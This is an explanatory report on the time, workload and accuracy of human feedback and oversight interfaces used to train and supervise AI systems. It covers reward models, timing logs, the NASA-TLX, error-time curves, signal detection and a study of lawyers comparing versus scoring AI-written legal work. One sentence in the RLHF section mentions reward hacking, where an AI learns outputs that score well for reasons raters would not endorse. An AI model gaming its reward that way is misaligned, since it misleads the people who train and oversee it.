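# Measuring the Human Effort Cost of Oversight and Feedback Interfaces

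## What do people do when they give feedback to an AI or oversee it?

Oversight and feedback interfaces are the screens on which people judge the work of an AI system. A company training a chatbot may show a person two answers to the same question and ask which is better, or show one answer and ask for a score. An AI agent, which can take actions such as sending email or changing files, may have to stop and get a person's permission first. These judgments take time and attention, and some are wrong. The time they take and the number of errors depend partly on the design of the screen and partly on the length and difficulty of what it shows.

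Researchers call the people who do this work annotators, labelers or evaluators. The word "rater" covers them all, from the crowdworker who compares chatbot answers to the user who approves an agent's next step.

### From judgments to a trained AI

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) traces reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to the observation that people can often recognise a good answer even though nobody has a formula for one. In RLHF, raters compare pairs of outputs from the AI. Developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which outputs people would prefer. The reward model then scores the AI's outputs in place of the raters while the AI trains.

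Wu (2025), in *Sailing by the Stars*, a survey of the field, describes the usual construction. The reward model is a language model with an extra part that returns a single number, the score, in place of text. Training adjusts it so that the answers raters chose score higher than the answers they rejected. The link between scores and choices is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answer A has the score a and answer B has the score b, then

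P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference between the scores, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1, and the formula gives A a 73% chance of winning. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Only the difference matters, so scores of 102 and 101 lead to the same prediction as 2 and 1.

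During training, the reward model receives a penalty for each comparison, equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the rater's choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. Training adjusts the gap between the two scores in proportion to the probability the model gave to the option the rater didn't choose, which is 0.27 if the rater chose A and 0.73 if the rater chose B. So a mistaken click on B pushes the scores in the wrong direction almost three times as strongly as a correct click on A pushes them in the right one.

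Some versions of the formula account for such mistakes. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) multiply the scores by a factor β that represents the rater's consistency. At β = 0 every choice is random, and at β = 0.5 the 73% in the example falls to 62%. In their baseline experiments they set β to infinity, which represents a rater who never makes mistakes.

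Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often have no settled preference to report and construct one on the spot from cues on the screen. Removing the most inconsistent raters from the data flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

Once the reward model is ready, developers use it to train the AI. The AI writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm changes the AI to make high-scoring answers more likely. A common algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how much a single update can change the AI. Raters take no part in this process. Wu lists "reward hacking" among the dangers of this process, where the AI can learn to produce outputs that score well for reasons the raters would not endorse. Some developers skip the reward model and train the AI directly on the comparisons,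 a method called direct preference optimization, but they still need people to make the comparisons.

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, which is how often it gives the higher score to the answer the rater chose, measured on comparisons kept out of training. Guessing would get 50%. A reward model can't reach 100% where raters disagree, and they often do. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025), new raters judged 1,000 pairs from a public set of comparisons about helpfulness, and their choices matched the original ones only 59% of the time. If, for example, one label in five were wrong at random, a reward model that always picked the better answer would have a measured accuracy of 80%, and one that picked it nine times in ten would have 74%.

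### The interfaces and the signals they return

Suppose a tenant moved out 45 days ago, her landlord still has her deposit, and she asks a chatbot what she can do. The law where she lives gives landlords 30 days to return a deposit, but the chatbot tells her, in four well-organised paragraphs, to wait because the landlord has 60. A rater could see this answer on any of five screens.

| Interface | What the rater does | Signal |
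|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Reads the answer beside a shorter one that has the deadline right, and picks the better of the two | One bit: A or B |
| Rating | Reads the answer alone and gives it 6 out of 10 | A number |
| Rubric scoring | Awards points from a written list: correct deadline 0 of 3, useful next steps 2 of 2, plain language 1 of 1 | A number for each criterion |
| Critique | Marks "60 days" and writes "the limit is 30 days" | Located faults, with reasons |
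| Approval | Sees that the chatbot, now acting as the tenant's agent, wants to email the landlord and agree to wait, and refuses | A veto (or permission) |

A comparison between two answers conveys one bit, so a rater who prefers the longer answer for its thoroughness also rewards everything else in it, including a wrong deadline. A ten-point score can convey more than three bits if the rater uses the whole scale, but it doesn't show why an answer lost four points. A rubric gives some indication of why, but someone has to write it before the first judgment, and those hours count as effort too. A critique gives the most information because it identifies the exact words that need to change.

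Each type of feedback must be incorporated into the reward model differently. Metz and colleagues train on ratings by minimizing the squared difference between the predicted and actual scores, and on comparisons with the Bradley-Terry formula. A correction is treated as a comparison in which the corrected version is preferred to the original. Written critiques are harder to use because the algorithms that train the AI require numbers. Wu describes reward models that write their own critiques, and others that produce both a critique and a score.

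Metz and colleagues also tested six kinds of feedback in ten simulated tasks, such as controlling a walking robot or merging into traffic. Several kinds did about as well as comparisons, and some did better. But a program generated all the feedback, with 10,000 items allotted to most kinds, and a full demonstration of the task counted as one item, just as a single click did. Demonstrations would surely have taken human raters far longer, so the experiment can rank the kinds of feedback by how much a model learns per item, but not per hour of a rater's time.

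Comparisons are popular partly because people are thought to find them easier than absolute scores, which experiments can test. But researchers use a mix of formats. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, read 284 computational-linguistics papers in which people had judged long AI-written texts. Yes-or-no judgments appeared in 26% of the papers, pairwise comparisons in 22%, agree-disagree scales in 22% and numeric scales in 21%. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) finds that technical reports on RLHF often give only partial reasons for such design choices, or none.

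### Oversight while the system runs

Unlike the other four screens, the approval prompt is meant for human oversight. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues' report of a 2025 research seminar, defines human oversight as monitoring an AI-supported task and intervening in it, typically while the system runs, to reduce risks sufficiently. Approving each output is one form of oversight. An overseer may also watch a stream of decisions and step in when something looks wrong, correct a result, or stop the system.

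The seminar's participants say that an overseer needs access to the relevant facts, the power to change what happens, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. An approval prompt that reads "Send email to landlord?" lets the tenant stop the email but gives them almost no information about what might be wrong with it.

The EU's AI Act uses a narrower concept of oversight. Article 14 concerns high-risk systems and their dangers to health, safety and fundamental rights. It requires that someone oversee the system during use and be able to intervene, for instance by overriding an output or stopping the system. A private user such as the tenant has no duty of oversight under the Act.

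In feedback for training, a rater's comparison is pooled with thousands of others before it affects the model. A single bad comparison seldom matters much, but a mistake that many raters share will end up in the reward model. An approval during oversight takes effect at once, so if the tenant approves the email, it goes to her landlord. Developers pay for a training set up front, while oversight takes someone's attention for as long as the system is in use. Feedback and oversight can overlap, since a developer may log the tenant's refusal and train on it later.

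### Reading, checking, deciding, entering

To make any of these judgments, a rater reads the output, checks its facts, decides on a verdict and enters it. The time per judgment is the time these four steps take together. Adding this up over all judgments gives the human effort behind a dataset, measured in rater-hours. If three raters each judge 10,000 pairs at two minutes a pair, the dataset takes 1,000 rater-hours.

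De Langis and colleagues looked most closely at how people read. They blurred the text on the screen and had 300 people uncover it with the mouse, a few words at a time, so that the computer could record what each person read and for how long. Raters spent about a third of a second per word. At that rate, an average pair of answers, 272 words in total, takes up to a minute and a half. In 54% of trials, raters went back to something they had already read, most often the answer they ended up choosing. They also skipped text, mostly towards the end, and skipped more of the answer they rejected. The researchers conclude that people often make up their minds before they finish reading. Some raters might therefore miss a wrong deadline in the chatbot's last paragraph. The method also affects these figures, since some participants complained that the mouse slowed them down, and the researchers had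 left out the longest tenth of the material.

Checking a chatbot's answer can take far longer than reading it. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) hired three professional annotators to check chatbot answers to questions about misleading stories from Japanese social media. The average answer contained 11.3 separate claims. For each claim, the annotators looked through up to ten web pages and recorded whether the evidence supported it, which took three minutes on average. The work took 294 person-hours for 170 answers, or about 35 minutes per answer for each annotator. These times exclude the search for evidence, because software had already found the pages. The researchers also excluded PDF files because they were too slow to go through. Of the claims that the evidence could settle, 21% were false.

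These two studies used different texts, so the minute and a half and the 35 minutes are not directly comparable. Still, the times suggest that a rater who picks the better of two factual answers in a couple of minutes has mostly taken the facts on trust, unless the rater already knew them.

The time raters spend deciding is hard to separate from the time they spend reading, because they begin to decide while they read. One sign of deciding in the mouse records is a loop, where the rater moves from one answer to the other and back. Loops occurred in about 18% of cases and were more common among raters who disagreed with each other, while simple re-reading was more common among those who agreed. Going back over a text may therefore reflect either care or indecision, and timing alone is not enough to distinguish them.

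Entering the verdict takes one click in a comparison but can take several minutes of typing in a critique. The annotators in the Japanese study fell between the two, because they had to paste in the address of the page they relied on, quote the passage, and mark the shortest stretch of text that would make a false claim true if rewritten. Their three minutes per judgment include all of these steps.

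An interface can reduce the effort one part of the task takes while increasing the effort another takes. Putting two answers side by side doubles the reading, but it may make the decision easier. A summary of the evidence shortens both the reading and the checking. In *Efficiency and Effectiveness of LLM-Based Summarization of Evidence in Crowdsourced Fact-Checking* (2025), crowdworkers who saw summaries judged the truth of statements faster than those who saw the full evidence, and performed comparably.

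### What papers leave out

Papers that announce a better reward model normally report how much the model improved and how many labels were used. They seldom report how much human work each label took or how often labels were wrong. No audit has counted how often reward model papers omit these figures, but two large audits of human judgment in computational linguistics suggest a similar pattern.

Of the 284 papers that Mei and colleagues audited, 85% reported the number of items that people judged, but only 46% reported how much the raters agreed, and 29% mentioned payment. Half the papers reported seven or fewer of the 20 details on the audit's checklist. The checklist did not include time per judgment.

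Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used a language model to extract information about 2,667 annotation tasks from 2018 to 2025, after testing it against their own reading of 41 papers. Papers reported the number of items for 86.0% of tasks and mentioned rater training for 18.7%. The workload category in their scheme covers the number of people and items but not hours. They also found that papers describe the human work in less detail when it is used to evaluate a model than when it is used to build a dataset. Since they chose papers that mention human judgment in the title or abstract, reporting rates across the whole field may well be lower.

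Raters can agree on a wrong answer, so agreement can't replace an error rate. It is often the only evidence of reliability that a reader gets, but *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* cites a review that found no agreement statistics in the methods sections of most major RLHF papers.

Niwa and colleagues are an exception. They report the hours, the number of judgments and the price of $2.50 per judgment. They also had two more people relabel a sample of 50 claims, and all the factuality labels matched on 94% of them. At their rate, another 10,000 judgments of the same kind would take about 500 rater-hours and cost $25,000.

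## How can the effort and accuracy of a judgment be measured?

### Logged time

Annotation software usually measures the time per judgment from when the rater opens an item to when they submit a verdict. This measure takes no extra work to collect, but it includes any interruptions, and a few very long times can distort the average.

*TurkScanner* (2019), a study of small paid tasks on the crowdwork site Amazon Mechanical Turk, reported a mean working time of 278 seconds and a median of 148 over 7,608 tasks. Researchers often use the median to describe a typical judgment because a forgotten browser tab barely changes it, but it is a poor basis for estimating total time. Multiplying the number of tasks by the median gives 313 hours, while multiplying by the mean gives 587, the total of the recorded times. Anyone who wants rater-hours has to decide which of the long times were work and which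 were breaks.

The bluntest way to remove breaks from timing data is a cut-off. *Thinking in Structures* (2026) timed people writing test questions about spatial reasoning and discarded sessions above a limit based on the quartiles of all the times. In the usual version of this rule, if a quarter of sessions take under 100 seconds and a quarter take over 200, the limit is 200 plus one and a half times the difference, or 350 seconds. The rule also removes slow work. A six-minute session is discarded whether the rater was checking a legal deadline or making coffee, and hard items lose the most data because they take longer.

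Another method estimates working time from the gaps between logged actions. *WeBWorK log files as a rich source of data* (2020) estimates homework time from when students logged in or submitted answers, and treats gaps longer than a set threshold as absence. Suppose a rater's clicks are 2, 3, 12, 4 and 25 minutes apart. If every gap over 10 minutes counts as a break, the rater worked for 9 minutes. A 15-minute threshold gives 21 minutes, and a 30-minute threshold gives 46. The students' estimated times also grew with the threshold. Reading produces no clicks, so a short threshold can leave out time spent carefully reading a long answer.

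Workers in *TurkScanner* could choose which of several measurements matched their true working time. They chose the total time for 50% of tasks, a timer they controlled with a button for 33%, and the time the page was in focus for 10%. They gave their own figure for the other 7%.

Very short times are also hard to interpret, because the judge may have read quickly or clicked carelessly. For *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students each compared 60 pairs of AI-written stories. Their median times ranged from 108 to 418 seconds a pair. A pair had about 900 words, so the fastest student read more than eight words a second while also entering six verdicts on each pair. The researchers kept this student's data because the student was a practised reader with a steady pace, and because leaving the data out changed the results by only 2 to 4 percentage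 points, about as much as leaving out a slower student. But leaving out one student could hardly have exposed careless clicking. The students favoured one type of model in 55% of their overall votes, so removing someone who clicked at random would have moved that figure by about one point.

Time is also a weak guide to quality. *Time-Sensitive Bayesian Information Aggregation for Crowdsourcing Systems* (Venanzi, Guiver and colleagues, 2015) analysed judgments of whether a web address matched a name in a news article. Very quick and very slow judgments were less accurate overall. But when 13 items were examined individually, slower judgments were clearly better on three and clearly worse on two. Workers could match "Switzerland" at a glance, while an ambiguous name such as "Southern Avenue" might require them to open the page.

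*Much Ado About Time* (2016) reports on 674 workers who labelled videos. The time workers took had a correlation of 0.227 with recall (the share of what was there that a worker found) and 0.036 with precision (the share of a worker's labels that were right). Time therefore accounts for only about 5% of the variation in recall, and even less for precision. A minimum time can screen out people who aren't trying, but above that minimum, slower raters aren't necessarily more accurate.

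### The NASA-TLX

Two raters may each spend five minutes on a pair of answers, even though one of them finds the task much harder. Researchers usually measure this difference by asking the raters about it. The NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, is a questionnaire that Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland developed at NASA in the 1980s to assess pilots' workload. After a task, people give six ratings from 0 to 100 in steps of five. The ratings and weights below are an invented example for a rater who has spent an hour comparing long answers.

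| Scale | Question | Rating | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | How much thinking and perceiving did the task take? | 80 | 5 |
| Physical demand | How much physical activity? | 10 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | How much time pressure did you feel? | 60 | 4 |
| Performance | How well did you do? (0 is perfect, 100 is failure) | 40 | 2 |
| Effort | How hard did you have to work? | 70 | 3 |
| Frustration | How irritated, stressed or discouraged were you? | 40 | 1 |

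The raw score is the average of the ratings, here 50. For the weighted score, the rater also picks the scale that contributed more to the load in each of the 15 possible pairs. A scale's weight is the number of times the rater picks it. The weighted score is the sum of each rating times its weight, divided by 15, which here is 65.

Pahr and Di Bartolomeo (2025), in *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies*, found a gap of the same size in real answers. The seven people who completed the full questionnaire had an average score of 65.29 with weights and 51.81 without. The study also used the NASA-TLX to measure the load of filling in the NASA-TLX. The full version took a median of 156 seconds and had a median frustration rating of 70, compared with 81 seconds and a rating of 40 for the ten people who got the raw version. The researchers still favour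 the weights because they show what each person found demanding.

In *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*, a review of workload measurement in human-computer interaction, Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025) call the weighting obsolete. The most important scale can count for no more than a third of the total, however much it matters, and if a rater ranks the scales consistently, one of them gets no weight. Hart reviewed 29 comparisons of the raw and weighted scores, which had found the raw score more sensitive, less sensitive or equally sensitive, and concluded that "it seems you can take your pick". Most researchers now use the raw score, but the two versions can differ by 15 points, so a score means little unless the paper names the version. Only 16 of the 75 conference papers that Babaei and colleagues examined named the version they used.

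Both versions produce a single total, which hides what caused the load. If a second rater gave 30 for mental demand and 90 for frustration, but otherwise answered like the rater in the table, the raw score would again be 50. But the first rater might need shorter answers, while the second might need a less irritating screen. *A Survey on Measuring Cognitive Workload in Human-Computer Interaction* (Kosch et al., 2023) includes this problem in what it calls the "hidden cost" of the questionnaire.

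Researchers can reduce the problem by reporting the six ratings beside the total. *Just Like This* (2026), an interface study that used the raw score, reports both. Babaei and colleagues warn against treating any single scale as a measure of workload. Hart and Staveland chose the scales because they correlated with workload, and a rating of mental demand describes the task more than its effect on the person.

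Scores on the NASA Task Load Index are hard to interpret. In one study that Babaei and colleagues review, people who had done nothing but wait gave average scores of 12.0 and 14.8. Another found that ratings follow workload along an S-shaped curve, so a score of 80 doesn't mean a third more work than a score of 60. Bolton, Biltekoff and Humphrey (2023) also object to the arithmetic in *The Mathematical Meaninglessness of the NASA Task Load Index*. The performance scale runs from good to poor while the others run from low to high, and Taylor (2026) found in *Tipping the Scales* that this reversal confuses people and leads to wrong answers.

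Studies disagree on whether the questionnaire can detect a difference between two interfaces. Babaei and colleagues gave it and a newer workload questionnaire to 100 people who tried an unfamiliar way of entering text. They found little evidence that scores on the two questionnaires agreed or changed with the difficulty of the task. In *Synthetic TLX*, Kuo, Morris and colleagues (2026) had 162 people write emails, shop on a mock website or question a chatbot, and deliberately made some versions of each task harder. People gave the harder versions significantly higher scores in all three tasks.

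A difference in study design may explain the conflict. Kuo and colleagues had each person rate an easy version and two harder ones, whereas Babaei and colleagues gave the easy and hard versions to different people. One person may rate the same effort 40 that another rates 60, but this matters less when everyone rates both versions. A comparison of two feedback screens should therefore have the same raters use both, in varying order.

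Kuo and colleagues also tried to predict the scores without people. They instructed an AI model to carry out the tasks as if it were a human user and then rate them. Across 54 averages, the model's ratings correlated with people's at up to 0.834. However, the averages cover all six scales, so the correlation partly reflects easy predictions, such as that writing an email takes little physical effort.

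The forecast was also wrong about which kind of difficulty was more demanding. Some of the harder versions had more complex content, while others had poor presentation, such as walls of text or item names that appeared only under the cursor. People found complex content somewhat more demanding in the email task and poor presentation more demanding on the website. The model predicted the opposite for both tasks. Simulated raters might help a designer find obvious problems, but these results don't justify trusting them to identify whether a screen or its content is causing the load.

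### Sensors

Eye trackers, pupil measurements, heart monitors and brain recordings can track a rater's effort during the task, while a questionnaire comes after it. These measurements also don't depend on how a person uses a rating scale. But Kuo and colleagues report no consensus on which signal is most reliable, and some of the equipment is too specialised for most raters to have. Measuring effort also doesn't establish accuracy. In a study of people overseeing a coding agent, sensor readings didn't distinguish good oversight from bad.

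### Error-time curves

A rater can nearly always save time by accepting more mistakes, so neither time nor error rate means much alone. In *Measuring Crowdsourcing Effort with Error-Time Curves*, Cheng, Teevan and Bernstein (2015) combine the two in a single measure. They give workers tasks with known answers under several time limits, in random order, and block input once the limit has passed. Then they plot the share of wrong or missing answers against the time allowed, fit a smooth curve, and take the area under it as the effort. They recommend using at least seven time limits and ten workers.

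Suppose raters have to find the one false sentence in a short answer. With invented numbers, the plot might look like this, turned on its side so that time runs down the page:

```
Time limit   Raters who fail to find the false sentence
  0 s        ████████████████████  100%
 10 s        ███████████████████    95%
 20 s        ███████████████        75%
 30 s        ████████               40%
 40 s        ███                    15%
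 50 s        █                       5%
 60 s                                0%
```

Joining the ends of the bars gives the curve. Multiplying the average error in each ten-second stretch (97.5% in the first, 85% in the second, and so on) by ten seconds and adding the results gives an area of 28 seconds. If a new screen highlights every date and number, and the errors at 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 seconds fall to 85%, 45%, 15%, 5% and 0%, the area shrinks to 20 seconds. The new screen therefore saves about eight seconds of effort at the same quality. When guessing would sometimes succeed, as in a choice between two answers, the researchers first rescale the errors so that pure guessing counts as 100%.

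The curve also shows how long people need to do the task well. Cheng and colleagues measure this as the time at which the error rate falls to 10%, which is 45 seconds in the first example. Their workers took 10.9 seconds on average to find a spelling error when they had no time limit, but 5.5 seconds was enough for a 10% error rate.

Comparing interfaces by logged time alone can lead to picking the wrong design, because the time workers take without a limit can differ from the time they need to reach a given accuracy. Without a limit, workers took 6.9 seconds to type a label for a picture and 6.4 seconds to choose one from a list of 16. But to label pictures with 10% errors, they needed only 4.2 seconds when typing and 5.0 seconds when choosing.

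In *Embracing Error to Enable Rapid Crowdsourcing*, Krishna, Hata and colleagues (2016) deliberately pushed workers to a speed at which they made mistakes. They flashed pictures for a tenth of a second each and asked workers to press a key when they saw, for example, a dog. Combining the key presses of five workers gave 97% precision for half a second of work per picture. Three workers at their own pace needed 5.1 seconds for the same precision. Workers reported no measurable increase in workload. The method misses some pictures, which may be acceptable in a dataset but not in an approval prompt.

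Error-time curves require known answers and repeated testing, which takes little work for tasks that last a few seconds but would take much more for the 35-minute fact checks in the Japanese study. The area measures how errors fall with time, not how many remain, so it can be misleading when a task stays hard however long people have. For example, a fault that raters almost never find could produce a small area.

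### Catch rates and false alarms

The share of correct verdicts can be a misleading measure of accuracy because it depends heavily on how common faults are. In the data that Venanzi and colleagues analysed, 78% of the web addresses didn't match the name, so someone who answered "no match" every time would have been right 78% of the time. The workers were right 77.0% of the time in the United States and 67.8% in India.

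Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell a signal from noise, avoids this problem by measuring two rates separately. The catch rate is the share of faulty outputs that a rater flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound outputs they flag. A rater who flags everything has a catch rate of 100%, but also a false alarm rate of 100%.

The theory assumes that every output arouses some degree of suspicion. Suspicion varies from one output to the next along a bell curve, and the curve for faulty outputs lies higher than the curve for sound ones. The rater flags whatever exceeds a personal threshold. Two numbers describe this rater. The sensitivity d′ ("d-prime") is the distance between the two curves, in standard deviations, and the criterion c is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them:

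d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Suppose a rater flags 60% of faulty outputs and 10% of sound ones. Since z(60%) is 0.253 and z(10%) is −1.282, d′ is 0.253 + 1.282 = 1.535, and c is (1.282 − 0.253)/2, or about 0.51. A positive c means that the rater is reluctant to flag. A rater with a d′ of zero can't tell faulty outputs from sound ones.

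| Rater | Catch rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant | 60% | 10% | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Neutral | 78% | 22% | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Suspicious | 90% | 40% | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| More discerning | 78% | 10% | 2.1 | 0.3 |

The suspicious rater catches 50% more faults than the reluctant one but is no better at telling good outputs from bad. An instruction such as "flag anything doubtful" could turn a reluctant rater into a suspicious one, and a designer who measured only the catch rate would mistake that change for an improvement. The last row shows a real improvement.

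Being suspicious also creates work. If 50 outputs in 1,000 are faulty, the reluctant rater catches 30 and wrongly flags 95, while the suspicious rater catches 45 and wrongly flags 380. If someone then spends five minutes on each flagged output, catching the extra 15 faults takes 25 more hours. Whether they are worth that time depends on how much harm a missed fault does, which d′ doesn't measure.

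The same model can be used to compare interfaces. If a rater sees a faulty output beside a sound one and has to pick the sound one, the choice depends only on which output seems more suspicious, and the threshold no longer matters. The expected share of correct choices is the proportion of the bell curve below d′/√2. For a d′ of 1.535, that is 86%, while the neutral rater with the same sensitivity gets 78% right when judging single outputs. Accuracy percentages from comparison and approval interfaces therefore aren't directly comparable.

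### Seeded errors

To calculate either rate, researchers need to know which outputs are faulty. One way is to plant the faults. For example, a researcher changes "30 days" to "60 days" in a correct answer about rental deposits, then mixes it in with unaltered answers. Raters judge the whole set without knowing which answers are tests. Someone also has to verify the unaltered answers, because otherwise a rater who finds a real fault in one is counted as raising a false alarm.

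Krishna and colleagues put a few known pictures into each stream to measure every worker's reaction time and to reject workers who responded to none of them. *Understanding Workers, Developing Effective Tasks, and Enhancing Marketplace Dynamics* (Jain, Das Sarma and colleagues, 2017) studied a crowdwork marketplace where workers did test tasks with known answers before starting the real ones, and their results became a trust score. The researchers had no correct answers for the real tasks, so they used this score as a stand-in for accuracy. People may be more careful during a test at the start than hours later, which is an argument for spreading seeded errors through the real work.

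A catch rate based on few seeded errors is imprecise. If a rater catches 12 out of 20, the measured rate is 60%, with a margin of error of about 21 percentage points. With 200 seeded errors and the same rate, the margin is about 7 points. A perfect score causes a separate problem, because z(100%) is infinite. A common correction adds 0.5 to the number of catches and 1 to the number of seeded errors, so ten out of ten becomes 10.5 out of 11, or about 95%.

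The method also tests raters only on the kinds of faults that someone thought to plant. A changed number may be much easier to spot than a plausible argument with a missing step. If a tenth of the test set is faulty but only a hundredth of real outputs are, raters may also be more suspicious during the test than usual.

### Agreement

When nobody knows the right answers, researchers often have several people judge the same item and report how often they agree. *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (Daniel, Kucherbaev and colleagues, 2018), a survey of the field, treats this consistency as separate from accuracy.

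Two raters can agree more often without being more accurate. Suppose each is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions. If their mistakes are independent, they are both right on 64% of the questions and both wrong on 4%, so they agree on 68%. If they make exactly the same mistakes, they agree on every question. Shared training, shared instructions or a persuasive style in the outputs could all lead raters to make the same mistakes.

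Statistics such as kappa correct for agreement that would occur by chance, but not for errors that raters share. Kappa is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by one minus the chance agreement. Two raters who each approve a random 90% of outputs will agree 82% of the time, and their kappa is zero.

The story comparisons show that agreement can be a poor measure of accuracy. The seven students agreed on their overall preference only 51.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.035. Their comments suggest that some valued clarity and others emotional depth, so the low agreement may not reflect careless work, although the researchers couldn't rule out carelessness.

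AI judges gave far more uniform verdicts on the same stories. Their combined scores, averaged over five qualities, favoured the models that reason before writing in 59 of 60 pairs. In one set of 20 pairs, the scores favoured those models 19 times, while the students gave them only 43% of their overall votes. Three of the five judge set-ups ran on the same underlying model, which may partly explain their agreement.

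## Is comparing two answers quicker and more accurate than scoring one?

Experiments only partly support the common belief that comparing two answers is easier than scoring one. People usually agree with each other more when they compare, and a comparison can take less than half as long as scoring with a detailed rubric. But giving a simple score can be as quick as making a comparison or quicker, and ranking many outputs takes far more comparisons than scores.

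### Thurstone's argument

The psychologist Louis Thurstone published the classic case for comparison in 1927 as the "law of comparative judgment". He assumed that the same thing makes a slightly different impression on a person each time, and that these impressions vary along a bell curve. Someone who compares two things picks the one that makes the stronger impression at that moment. If the average impressions are a and b, and each varies independently with a standard deviation of σ, then

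P(A beats B) = Φ((a − b) / (σ√2))

where Φ is the share of the standard bell curve that lies below a given value. If the averages are one standard deviation apart, the better answer wins 76% of the time. The Bradley-Terry formula has the same form but uses a logistic curve in place of the bell curve.

Scoring requires the extra step of turning an impression into a number, and raters do this differently. A strict rater might give two answers 4 and 5, while a lenient one gives them 7 and 8. Both prefer the second answer, so their comparisons would match. But if the strict rater scores only the better answer and the lenient rater only the worse one, the worse answer gets the higher score, 7 to 5. If strictness varies between raters as much as one rater's impressions vary, the chance that the better answer gets the higher score falls from 76% to 69% when different people score the two answers.

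Raters use scales very differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 15 experts scored Chinese paintings from 1 to 5. The experts' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, although they didn't all see the same paintings. One expert gave a 1 or a 5 only 10% of the time, while another did so 81% of the time.

When one person scores both answers, their strictness affects both scores equally, so it doesn't favor either answer. Comparing the answers directly could still work better, because a coarse scale produces ties, a rater's standards can drift between scores, and a rubric can omit something important.

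### Lawyers comparing and scoring

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested comparison against rubric scoring with 51 lawyers, who had a median of ten years' experience. The lawyers judged AI-written work on 30 tasks typical of large law firms, such as summarising a credit agreement or drafting questions for potential jurors.

To get outputs whose order of quality was known in advance, the researchers instructed an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, to write work that was excellent, good or intermediate on six qualities, including analytical depth, precision and completeness. They generated 50 versions at each level for every task, so two lawyers rarely saw the same text. For each task, a lawyer received one output from each level and either compared the three possible pairs or scored the three outputs with a rubric. The lawyers switched methods from one task to the next. Legal experts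 wrote the rubrics, which had 2 to 26 criteria.

| Measure | Comparison | Rubric score | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time per judgment | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes | |
| Win rate | 66.9% | 54.2% | 50% |
| Rank correlation | 0.908 | 0.150 | 0 |

The win rate is how often a lawyer preferred the output from the higher level or gave it more points, with ties counting as half. For the rank correlation, the researchers pooled all the lawyers' judgments on a task into one ranking of the three levels. A correlation of 1 means the ranking matched the intended order.

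Comparisons could produce a nearly perfect ranking, even though individual lawyers were wrong a third of the time, because their judgments were pooled. Each pair of levels received an average of 17 comparisons per task. If 17 people vote independently and each is right two times in three, the majority is right about 92% of the time. The pooled comparisons put the good level above the intermediate one on 93% of tasks, and the excellent level above the good one on 83%.

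Pooling helped the rubric scores much less, because the lawyers all used the same criteria and most of those criteria didn't separate the levels of quality. On a typical criterion, an excellent output earned the same points as an intermediate one 75.4% of the time, more points 14.1% of the time and fewer 10.5% of the time. Differences in strictness between lawyers can't explain the low win rate, since each lawyer scored all three outputs for a task.

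### How much of the advantage was length?

The better outputs were also longer. Someone who always picked the longer output would have matched the intended order in 99.3% of pairs. To find out how much this mattered, Yang and colleagues brought back 12 of the lawyers for another 300 comparisons. They took pairs each lawyer had already judged, kept the excellent output, and regenerated the weaker one to be longer than the excellent one by about as much as it had been shorter. For example, if the excellent output had 1,200 words, a weaker one of 800 would be regenerated at about 1,600.

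The excellent output's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. The researchers interpreted the drop with a simple model, which assumes that being longer helps an output as much as being shorter hurts it. If L is the effect of length in percentage points and Q is the effect of everything else, then

50 + Q + L = 70.3

50 + Q − L = 43.7

so L is 13.3 and Q is 7.0. The original advantage over guessing was 20.3 points, and length was associated with about 66% of it. With outputs of equal length, the model predicts that the excellent one would win 57% of the time, not far above the 54.2% that lawyers achieved with rubrics.

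These figures are rough, since the 95% confidence interval for the share of the advantage unrelated to length runs from 6% to 57%. Longer legal work may actually be better because it covers more, and forcing a model to meet a word count may change the quality of its work in other ways. The follow-up also didn't include rubric scoring, so the rubrics might have lost accuracy too.

The lawyers' speed suggests they took shortcuts. In half the pairs, one output was at least 595 words longer than the other. At the pace de Langis and colleagues measured, about a third of a second per word, reading the extra words would take more than three minutes, but the median comparison took less than two minutes. Lawyers had sometimes already read an output in an earlier pair, but many must have skimmed. Taking longer seems to have helped with comparisons. The win rate was 70.8% in the slower half of the data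 and 64.9% in the faster half. For rubric scores, the difference was less than a point.

Comparison may therefore have saved time partly because lawyers could judge answers by their length. A rubric makes this harder because the rater has to check for each item.

### Were the rubrics any good?

In the October 2026 survey *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges*, Nagl objects that nobody had validated JudgmentBench's rubrics against answers with known grades. He also points out that the three levels raised or lowered all six qualities together. Real answers differ in which issues they cover, and rubrics are designed to detect those differences.

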